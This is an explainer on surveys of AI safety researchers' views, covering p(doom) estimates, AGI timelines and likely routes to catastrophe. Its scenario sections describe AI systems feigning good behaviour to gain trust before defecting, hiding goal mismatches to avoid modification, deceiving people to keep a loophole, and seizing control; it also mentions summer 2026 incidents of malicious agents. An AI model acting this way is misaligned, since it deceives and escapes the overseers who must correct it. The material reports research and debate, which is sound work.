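# What AI safety researchers believe: surveys and maps of opinion in the field

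## Who counts as an AI safety researcher, and who has surveyed them?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its central technical problem is alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. People in the field worry mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most work, and about the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or control. They informally call their estimate of that chance p(doom), and they call their estimates of when AGI will arrive timelines. Much of the field's early staff and money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources.

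Since 2020, several people have surveyed a few dozen or a hundred AI safety researchers at a time to find out what the field believes. What their results mean depends first on whom they counted as a researcher, and their criteria differed.

### Where the field begins and ends

The core of the field is technical safety research, which Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, described as the search for ways to make sure that very powerful AI does lasting good. It includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), training methods that make models behave as intended, tests for dangerous abilities, and some mathematical theory that isn't about any particular model.

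Outside the core of the field, some people work on governance, which includes regulation, companies' safety policies and agreements between states. Whether they count as "AI safety researchers" is a matter of taste. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies long-term AI risk, first planned to survey only technical researchers at five organisations. Rohin Shah, who commented on his draft questions, suggested adding strategists, forecasters and the staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has funded much of the field, and Bensinger agreed. Respondents could tick technical work, governance or strategy work, or both, and a few ticked neither. At OpenAI, an employee posted the questionnaire in a chat channel of 85 people and told them to reply only if they fitted the description, so each person decided whether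 they counted.

It is also hard to identify safety researchers by where they work. Many people at universities and AI companies spend part of the week on alignment methods and the rest on ordinary model-building, and would call themselves language-model researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offered respondents a choice between academic researcher, industry engineer or researcher, and "AI safety researcher or professional". A professor who works on alignment could accurately choose the first or the last.

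People who call their field AI ethics study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Many of them doubt that AGI is near or think that talk of extinction crowds out their own subject. Some machine-learning researchers share the complaint. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam objected that vague talk of extinction draws attention from "mundane but much more urgent issues that are happening right now". Someone who works to stop an algorithm from wrongly denying people benefits is making AI safer in the ordinary sense, but such people rarely call themselves AI safety researchers and are seldom on the mailing lists used to distribute the surveys. In the surveys, "AI safety researcher" mostly means someone who worries about advanced AI in particular.

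### How many there are

In September 2025, known AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy or advocacy. A similar count in 2022 came to about 400, but it missed some organisations that were included in 2025, so growth was somewhat slower than the two totals suggest.

These totals are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and they err in both directions. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge was counted as 25 people, though a member of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley was counted as 10, though one of its own people would have said 18. The larger error is probably the omission of people who do safety research outside safety organisations. An automated reading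 of titles and abstracts found that 8.3% of the papers accepted by the leading machine-learning conferences for 2026, as of the middle of that year, dealt with AI safety, up from 0.3% in 2019. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers (150 of the 954 whose text was available) had a known safety organisation or funder behind it. The automated reading used a broad definition of safety, and some of the researchers it counted would not say they work in the field. Even so, much safety research is clearly now done outside the safety organisations.

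Other estimates fall on both sides of 1,100. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column about staffing at AI companies, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. In *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) put the number working on the most important challenges from AI at "a few thousand". These estimates are largely compatible, since Olson had company staff in mind and Qureshi counted anyone working on the gravest risks, including misuse of AI by people seeking power. The number of people whose main job is AI safety is probably above 1,100, in the low thousands, and rising. By one estimate, training fellowships for technical researchers will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026,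 though not all of them will stay in the field.

### The surveys

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent the earliest of the main surveys, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), to a hand-picked list of 135 researchers at about a dozen safety and governance organisations, plus some independents. They asked which route to catastrophe the researchers found most likely. Nine months later, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people: MIRI's research team, some people who had recently left OpenAI, and the long-term AI researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that closed in 2024.

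Later surveys recruited respondents differently. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) of AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, recruited almost everyone through an open post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. They promised to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible respondent. They report about 125 alignment researchers, but the donations they list total $3,720, which covers 93 respondents at $40 each.

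Field mainly surveyed AI researchers outside safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of those who stated a career, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. No whole number out of 111 gives 9.3%, but 8 out of 86 does. The average ratings he reports for the safety group are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people.

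Two surveys date from 2026. In February the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for a small group of leading figures in the field, polled the people due to attend, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put 14 statements to a named panel of 14 people, including the blogger Scott Alexander, the animal ethicist Oscar Horta and engineers at NVIDIA and Amazon. It then let anyone on the Effective Altruism Forum vote on those statements and one more, and collected 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement.

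| Survey | Fieldwork | Whom it reached | Respondents | Response rate | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | August 2020 | Researchers at leading safety and governance organisations, and some independents | 75 of 135 | 56% | Which routes to existential catastrophe are likeliest |
| Bensinger | May 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk, in seven groups | 44 of about 117 | about 38% | Risk from too little safety research, and from AI that does not do what its deployers intend |
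| Berg and colleagues (AE Studio) | 2024 | Alignment researchers who saw an open post | about 125 | unknown | State of the field, promising research directions, personality, guesses about colleagues' views |
| Field | published February 2025 | AI experts, few of them safety researchers | 111 of 1,090 | 10% | Familiarity with safety concepts, objections to safety arguments |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Summit attendees | 59 who agreed to publication | not given | Existential risk, AGI timelines, where resources should go |
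| CaML | 2026 | A named panel, then open polls | 14, then 1,444 votes over 15 polls | none for the open polls | Contested questions in alignment, including animals and risks of vast suffering |

The response rate is the share of people asked who answered. Clarke and colleagues asked 135 people and 75 answered, a rate of 56%. Bensinger's rate of 38% is less certain, because the number of people he asked, 117, is partly an estimate. CHAI's representative gave him a number from memory, and the OpenAI figure was one person's estimate of how many people in that 85-member channel fitted the description. Response rates can't be calculated for open posts or open polls, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. The section "Who is asked, and who answers?" discusses how much a low or unknown rate distorts the answers.

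### Medians, means and the middle half

Most of the surveys ask for a number, often a probability, and then boil dozens of answers down to one or two figures. The choice of figure matters more here than in most polling. Suppose seven people give their probability of catastrophe, and their answers, in order, are:

1%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 85%

The median is the middle answer, the fourth of the seven, which is 10%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which is 161 divided by 7, or 23%. Five of the seven people gave an answer below the mean.

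One person causes most of that gap. If the last respondent had said 50% instead of 85%, the mean would drop to 18% but the median would stay at 10%, because the median depends only on the middle answers. A low answer can't do much to balance a high one, because a probability can't go below zero. The most optimistic answer here is 9 points below the median, and the most pessimistic is 75 points above it. When most answers are low and a few are very high, the mean is almost always above the median.

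The interquartile range measures how far apart people are by giving the span that holds the middle half of the answers. Here the middle answer of the three below the median is 5%, and the middle answer of the three above it is 30%, so the range runs from 5% to 30%. Some papers report both ends, and others report only the distance between them, here 25 points. Like the median, the range doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

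Which average to use depends on what the reader wants to know. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean also reflects how worried the most alarmed minority is. But with 44 or 59 respondents, three or four people can move the mean by several points.

### Why anyone asks

The most practical reason to survey safety researchers is to decide what to work on. When Clarke and colleagues began, accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe had multiplied, and many existed only as blog posts that had received little scrutiny. Knowing which ones leading researchers found plausible would show which deserved closer analysis. Clarke and colleagues also wanted the full range of prominent researchers' opinions to be public, because those opinions influence everyone else's. The organisers of the 2026 summit asked directly which risks and sub-fields should get more resources and which should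 get less. The answers could change what gets funded, because perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute the field's hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and only a handful of people would need to change their minds.

Another reason for surveys is to inform policy. A legislator who hears that AI might kill everyone will want to know whether this is one person's fear or a common view among those who study the question. Field draws a parallel with climate science, where scepticism delayed policy, and adds that undue alarm does harm too. Van Erven took part in a large poll of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts but later regretted it, because the questions about extinction specified no mechanism. Katja Grace, who led that poll, replied in Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern, and that at least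 one survey should ask. Her argument is a sound reason to survey AI researchers in general. Safety researchers, however, mostly chose their work because they were already worried, so a legislator would learn less from the fact that they are worried than from how worried they are and about what.

Surveys can also correct mistaken ideas of what colleagues think. Berg and colleagues designed theirs to look for such mistakes, asking people to rate a statement for themselves and later to rate how far the alignment community as a whole believed it. Respondents misjudged their peers on several points, including AGI timelines. Bensinger started his survey to check his own 2017 estimate of how many safety researchers took the risk seriously, which he had quoted in an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. The estimate turned out to be too high.

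Some surveyors also have a cause of their own. CaML says it wanted to prompt discussion of topics that matter to its mission, and it chose its statements accordingly. AE Studio favours neglected approaches to alignment, and Berg and colleagues interpret several of their results as support for pursuing those approaches.

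## How likely do they think catastrophe is, and when do they expect AGI?

The newest survey answers to both questions come from a February 2026 poll by the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The 59 people who gave these estimates disagreed widely about the risk but much less about the date.

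The summit is invitation-only, and the organisers didn't say how many people they invited in 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) planned for about 160 attendees at an earlier edition, according to its *Summit on Existential Security 2023*. A committee of eight advisers picked some of them, and CEA asked about 25 other people to recommend lesser-known contacts. If the 2026 summit was about as large, the 59 would be a little over a third of attendees. The organisers acknowledge that leaving out people who didn't consent to publication adds to the bias from the guest list, which has itself been criticised (see "Who is asked, and who answers?"). They also say that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the published summary and that they checked every claim by hand.

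| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | 59 | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance | 48 | 2030 | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

### The risk estimates

The risk question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The most common answers fell between 20% and 29%. A second cluster answered 50% or more, including nine people (15%) who answered 70% or more. These high answers help explain why the mean is well above the median.

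Roughly a quarter of the respondents put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 50% or more. Nobody answered below 5%, which is unsurprising at a summit on existential risk.

The question behind the 25% figure doesn't mention AI and covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so the figure isn't quite a p(doom). One respondent said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war that follows the collapse of civilisation. Most of the other published comments are about losing control to AI, so AI probably accounts for most of the 25%, but the exact share is unknown.

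The figure is also much higher than the same people would give for extinction alone. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another said they wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. A third asked how much control most people have even now over what they do with their time. So two people who expected the same future could have given quite different answers.

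Two researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, have given enough detail to show how large the gap can be. In a discussion of the summit results, Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. For what would happen next, he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, whose guess is that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, in expectation, and would lead to literal extinction within 300 years about 25% of the time. Multiplying these together gives:

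- a 35% chance of takeover within ten years
- about 18% of people killed, in expectation (0.35 × 0.5)
- about a 9% chance of extinction (0.35 × 0.25)

All three numbers describe one set of beliefs, and a journalist could report the first or the last as "p(doom)".

### The AGI dates

The organisers defined AGI as an AI system or collection of systems that can fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. A job counts as automatable once machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, even if no employer has switched to them.

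This definition is demanding because many jobs involve physical work. Respondents mentioned construction workers, barbers and restaurant servers, and one expected robotics to be the bottleneck. That respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for jobs done entirely on a computer. So someone who answered 2033 might expect AI to be able to do nearly all office work sometime between 2030 and 2032.

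By this definition, 22% of respondents thought AGI was at least as likely as not to arrive by 2030, and 73% thought so for 2035. About half therefore chose a year from 2031 to 2035.

The middle half of the dates (2031 to 2036) measures how closely people's 50% dates agree, not how confident each person is. Three people could give 50% dates of 2032, 2033 and 2034, and each could still think there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before 2028 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2100.

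The same point came up when the organisers published the results. One reader argued that the survey understated the uncertainty about timelines, and cited two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's range for the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) ran from 2027 to 2195, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and 10% of a later one. Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. Shlegeris correctly replied that these ranges each describe one person's beliefs, whereas the survey reports many people's medians, and the reader conceded this. The ranges still show how uncertain individual forecasters can be. Both men are best known for a scenario with very early dates, yet they leave at least a 10% chance that superintelligence is more than a century away. The summit respondents' own ranges may be narrower,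 because the summit's AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence.

The survey's optional question about a 25% chance of AGI shows a little about individual uncertainty. The median answer was 2030 for a 25% chance and 2033 for a 50% chance, so a typical respondent put roughly a quarter of their probability before 2030, another quarter in the next three years, and half after 2033. The survey had no question about how that last half is distributed. It could all fall by 2040 or extend into the next century, and a plan that depends on AGI being near would fare very differently in the two cases.

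Single-date forecasts also get misreported and go out of date. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project says there were substantial errors in press coverage of its January forecasts, including a Guardian article whose headline described a delay to AI's possible destruction of humanity. The group has since updated its forecasts more than once, and in one later update it judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

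### Do people with shorter timelines worry more?

People who expect AGI soon have a reason to be more worried, since researchers would have less time to solve alignment and governments less time to react. Summit respondents who expected AGI sooner did tend to give higher risk estimates, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between a person's 50% date and their risk estimate was −0.25, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and −1 means a perfect one in which later dates go with lower risk.

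Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the risk estimates that a straight line through the dates accounts for:

(−0.25)² = 0.0625, or about 6%

The other 94% comes from everything else that people disagree about, plus the looseness of the estimates themselves.

The standard deviation of the risk estimates, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 24.2 points. On the fitted line, an AGI date one standard deviation earlier than average corresponds to a risk estimate about 6 points above the mean (0.25 × 24.2). Knowing respondents' AGI dates helps very little in guessing their risk estimates. Someone who guessed the mean every time would typically miss by 24.2 points, and someone who also used the dates would typically miss by 23.4.

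With only 59 people, the correlation of −0.25 could also be due to chance. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, and that calculation assumes the respondents were a random sample, which they weren't.

The link is probably weak partly because the dates don't vary much. The latest 50% date anyone gave was 2045, so every respondent sees at least a 50% chance that AGI will arrive more than half a century before 2100. Whether it comes in 2031 or 2036 matters only if those five years would make a difference to safety. Respondents who differ by 50 points on risk are more likely to disagree about how hard alignment is, or how well people will handle a powerful technology, than about dates. A survey that included people who expect AGI in 2080 might well find a stronger correlation. Timelines seem to matter more for what respondents want done about misaligned AI,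 which is covered in the section "Does the work match the priorities they state?"

### Have the estimates risen since 2020?

Two earlier surveys asked safety researchers about the probability of catastrophe, and it is tempting to line them up with the summit's.

| Survey | What people estimated | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse and war | any time | 10% | 23% |
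| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | The same | within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | A drastically worse future because of too little technical safety research | any time | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what their deployers intend | any time | 30% | 40% |
| Summit, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

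The closest match to the summit question is the 50-year question from 2020, which had a median of 5%, compared with 25% at the summit. But the summit question covers a longer period and every cause of catastrophe, and both differences raise its figure. The summit group was also different, because it included funders and others who support researchers' work as well as researchers themselves.

Comparing the two older surveys gives some idea of how much such differences matter. Clarke and colleagues counted almost any catastrophe that better handling of AI could have prevented, including a war that AI made worse. The second question in Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* counted only cases where AI systems fail to do what their deployers want. Nearly all of those cases also fall under the broader definition, so a group with consistent beliefs should give them a lower probability.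 But Bensinger's respondents, surveyed nine months later, gave a median three times as high as Clarke's.

The threefold gap probably comes mostly from who answered and how each survey worded the question, though opinion may also have shifted a little in those nine months. MIRI, whose staff tend to be pessimistic, employed 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 1 of the 43 who did so in the 2020 survey. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett used the term "existential catastrophe", while Bensinger described a future whose value is drastically less than it could have been. One of the three suggested that Bensinger's wording makes the outcome sound more likely, even though the two phrases should mean about the same.

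Differences in method were thus probably enough to move the median by 20 points between two surveys of overlapping groups. The summit's median is 15 points above one of the any-time medians from 2020–21 and 5 points below another. Even if the 59 summit respondents were a random sample of some larger group, chance alone would give their mean a margin of error of about 6 points either way, wide enough to include both of Bensinger's means.

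These surveys can't show whether safety researchers have become more worried since 2020. They may well have, since AI has advanced a great deal and many of them expect AGI within a decade. But to measure a change, someone would have to put the same question to the same people again, or at least to people chosen in the same way. The surveys also can't show whether timelines have changed, because neither of the older ones published AGI dates.

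In 2020, Clarke and colleagues also asked how likely catastrophe would be if people aligned with effective altruism, rationalism (a related movement centred on clear reasoning) or longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority) did no further work on AI safety and governance. In that scenario, the median estimate of catastrophe at any time rose from 10% to 25%, and the mean from 23% to 32%. Respondents were in effect crediting their own community with a large reduction in the risk. An estimate of p(doom) normally includes a guess about how well safety work will go, so a researcher can lower their figure because the field has grown, without thinking the technology has become less dangerous.

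### Estimates after the summer of 2026

The summit poll came before the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents acted maliciously without being told to. The same questions might get different answers now, but no newer survey appears to have asked them. In late July, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) presented a second round of CaML's polls, which 14 alignment researchers had already taken. The polls asked how far people agreed with statements about subjects such as AI suffering and the value of benchmarks, but didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe or a date for AGI.

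The newer estimates come from individuals. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September that the chance of human extinction within the next decade is over 10%. He also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and accused frontier labs of "gambling with our lives".

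Hubinger's 10% is probably more pessimistic than the summit's median of 25%, because it covers ten years instead of more than seventy and counts only extinction. If Hubinger shared Greenblatt's guess that one takeover in four ends in extinction, his figure would imply a 40% chance of takeover. But he may not share it, and someone who thinks a takeover would nearly always kill everyone could give the same 10% and consider a takeover much less likely.

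Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September, expects that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, people will permanently lose control of it. He thinks most people could then die. He didn't put a number on this forecast, and how worried he is overall depends on how likely he thinks companies are to build it without better alignment.

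Other public estimates vary far more than the answers to the summit poll. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, higher than any answer in the poll, and one of 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives a figure of 10–20% himself, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

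None of this shows whether safety researchers changed their minds over the summer. As Axios points out, prominent people in AI have given estimates in the same range as Hubinger's for years. His post reached a far larger audience than theirs did, and researchers who speak up during a public alarm are likely to be more worried than those who keep quiet.

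## Which routes to catastrophe do they expect?

Safety researchers disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe. The most direct evidence is still the August 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. Its respondents had no favourite scenario as a group, though many had one individually.

### The five scenarios

Clarke and colleagues told respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened. Respondents then divided 100% among five scenarios and an "other" option, according to how likely each was to have caused it.

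- "Superintelligence": One AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. It then brings about a future that contains very little of what people value.
- Influence-seeking AI: Training accidentally produces many AI systems that want influence, and they behave well for as long as that gets them trusted with more. Once they are capable enough they stop cooperating, and humans die out or permanently lose all say over the future.
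- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue what is easy to measure, such as a low number of reported crimes, instead of what people actually want, such as less crime. As these systems take over more of society's work, people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- War: Developments in AI lead to a war between humans or make one much worse. People do the damage deliberately, with nuclear, AI-enabled or other weapons, but it wouldn't have happened without AI.
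- Misuse: Someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe outside such a war. Terrorists might use it to invent a biological weapon, or a dictatorship might use it to make its rule permanent.

The first scenario takes its name from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the next two come from an essay by Paul Christiano. In all three, misaligned AI takes control from people, though gradually in the third. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the third with a robot police officer built to reduce the crime rate. The robot makes crimes as hard as possible to report, then deceives people so that nobody closes the loophole.

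Because the question assumes a catastrophe, the answers are shares of the total risk, not the probability of each scenario. If a respondent thought AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and gave war 20%, they put the overall chance of a catastrophe through war at 2%. A very worried researcher and a fairly relaxed one could divide up the 100% in the same way.

### Equal medians, unequal opinions

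The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for every named scenario and 20% for "other". The means were 15–18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other".

It would be easy to conclude that the typical respondent thought all five scenarios about equally likely. But people with strong and conflicting opinions can produce the same figures. Suppose six people each give 50% to a different option and 10% to each of the remaining five. Every option then gets one answer of 50% and five answers of 10%, which makes:

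- a median of 10%
- a mean of about 17% (100 divided by 6)

These are close to the real figures for the named scenarios, yet each of the six people clearly favours a different option. The median would also have been 17% if all six had been undecided and given every option an equal share.

Respondents' estimates varied a great deal. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more. The interquartile range was between 15 and 31 percentage points wide, depending on the scenario; for "Superintelligence" it ran from 5% to 20%. Most respondents (64%) gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios.

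Clarke and colleagues also report how far the answers were from the mean on average, which was 9 to 18 points. The figure for the six imaginary people is 11 points. It would be about 28 if each of them had put all 100% on a different option. So respondents had real preferences, but most of them hedged. (Whether their answers form camps is a separate question; see "Are there distinct factions or a range of views?".)

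Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers. Clarke and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be about the odds of a fair die). The median rating was 2, even though the instructions were not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

Adding the medians for separate scenarios understates how worried respondents were about misaligned AI. The medians for the three scenarios in which it takes control add up to at most 37.5%. But when Clarke and colleagues first added up each person's answers for the three, the median total was 50%. A very high answer for one scenario counts in full towards that person's total but barely moves the scenario's own median. The 50% is probably a slight underestimate, because at least a few of the scenarios respondents described under "other"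 were variations on the same three.

That still left about half of the risk for other causes. Alexander had expected war and misuse to rank higher than "Superintelligence", because even if the more speculative scenarios are right, people armed with AI could destroy the world first. The ranking may reflect the requirement that the catastrophe be existential. A war could kill billions and still leave survivors who eventually rebuild, whereas an AI system that took control could keep it.

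Respondents in government and policy work gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while those in technical work gave more to misaligned AI. Alexander estimated the difference at roughly 15% against 10% from the charts in the unpublished full paper. People may overrate the danger they work on, or they may have chosen that work because the danger worried them most.

In 2020, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence", the oldest scenario, since their first year in the field. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and anyone who joined earlier would have had to shift some probability to them. Clarke and colleagues point out that a respondent might lower the estimate because another scenario now seems likely to happen first, and still find a sudden takeover as plausible as ever.

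Respondents assigned the largest share of the risk to "other", which is harder to interpret. Most of the scenarios they described there had no public write-up, so hardly anyone had examined them.

### What interviewees described in 2023 and 2024

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, asking open-ended questions about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how it would most likely happen.

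Seven interviewees accepted some version of the scenario in which misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight could hold either view, because McLean counted only what people brought up, and not every topic came up in every interview.

In the usual version of the takeover story, someone builds a very capable AI agent whose goals don't quite match its operator's. It may hide the mismatch to avoid being modified, and it eventually seizes control because that would help it achieve its goals. In reply to the common objection that a computer program has no way to conquer anything, Adam Gleave argued that even an AI about as capable as he is could do serious damage if it could cheaply run a thousand copies of itself around the clock. By comparison, the team behind Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably had no more than 100 people.

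Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the story, thought it relied on an outdated picture of AI as a genie that misreads every request. If someone briefly describes a short script to a language model, it usually writes what they had in mind. He thought an AI could still take over, but only if a person told it to.

I think Turner's example is good evidence that language models understand what people want.

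Writing the script is weaker evidence that a more capable agent would have the same goals, since an AI that was only pretending to be aligned would write it too. Turner was also talking about the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, which did little on their own initiative.

Other interviewees described slower or less violent routes. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent extreme inequality at about 5%. Most people can sell their labour today, which limits how poor they can get. If AI does everything better than they can, that limit may disappear, and whether they share in the new wealth will depend on politics.

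Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running an economy with hardly any human input, until it no longer makes sense for humans to be in charge. Humans would survive in something like a wildlife preserve, perhaps Australia. Gillian Hadfield worried that institutions such as banks and courts would come to depend on AI that can't be trusted to follow social and legal rules. People would lose faith in those institutions, as depositors do in a bank run, and the economy could collapse. She thought recovery would be very hard because there is no recipe for building trust.

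Hadfield's story doesn't fit any of the five scenarios from 2020, and Belrose's fits only if someone causes the inequality on purpose. Respondents in 2020 may have had routes like these in mind when they gave so much weight to "other".

McLean often had to press interviewees for anything concrete. Four leaned strongly towards the view that events will be too complicated for a simple story. Richard Ngo expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur, in which case some catastrophes would fit two of the 2020 scenarios. Holly Elmore didn't think she needed a particular story, because nobody had shown her that AI couldn't cause such problems.

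The seven-to-two split might have been more lopsided with different interviewees. None of the 17 came from MIRI, where the takeover story has many of its strongest supporters; McLean approached some of its staff, but nobody was available. A reader of McLean's introduction to the interviews, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, objected that most of the 17 worked for AGI companies or were close to Open Philanthropy, and that such people are generally more optimistic than those at MIRI and similar groups.

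### The MIT survey of 272 experts

The largest recent survey to compare different AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

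The experts considered 24 risks, and each person rated only those they knew about. For each risk they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective ones. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under the first assumption:

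| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, no new measures | 95% confidence interval | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
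| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | under 10% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with the ones from 2020, because the question was very different. "Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a sufficiently expensive cyberattack would count even if it killed nobody and was nowhere near an existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. Those estimates may also be lower partly because forecasters tend to give extreme outcomes lower probabilities than subject experts do.

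The MIT percentages aren't shares of a total, either. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm and the other six more than 5%, so together they add up to more than 200%. The risks overlap heavily. For example, a biological weapon made with AI's help could count under both of the first two rows.

The table ranks risks by their average severity across all five levels of harm, not by how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones isn't in the top five, but the experts put its chance of catastrophic harm at 9% with practical measures, 8 points lower than without them. Their estimate without the measures must therefore have been about 17%, well above the figure for false information. Misaligned systems, malicious people and accidents can also all cause the harm in the first row, so the survey can't show how much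 of the danger the experts attributed to AI escaping human control, which was the clearest result in 2020.

The experts were also a much broader group, and many would probably not call themselves AI safety researchers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk managers from banks and other large companies, national policymakers, professors, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Of the 272 experts, 46% claimed expertise in misaligned AI and 37% in unfair discrimination. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 9 worked at a frontier AI company.

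Everyone in the survey, whatever their expertise, was asked which three risks worried them most for the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power, picked by 23.5%. If the experts had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have got 12.5%.

Concentration of power was not a separate scenario in 2020, when a dictatorship entrenched by AI would have counted as misuse. It has since become a more prominent worry among safety researchers too, and attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security wanted more work on AI-enabled takeovers by people (see "Does the work match the priorities they state?"). The MIT category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who expected the rich to get richer could rate it as severe without expecting anyone to seize power.

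## Do they think alignment research is on track?

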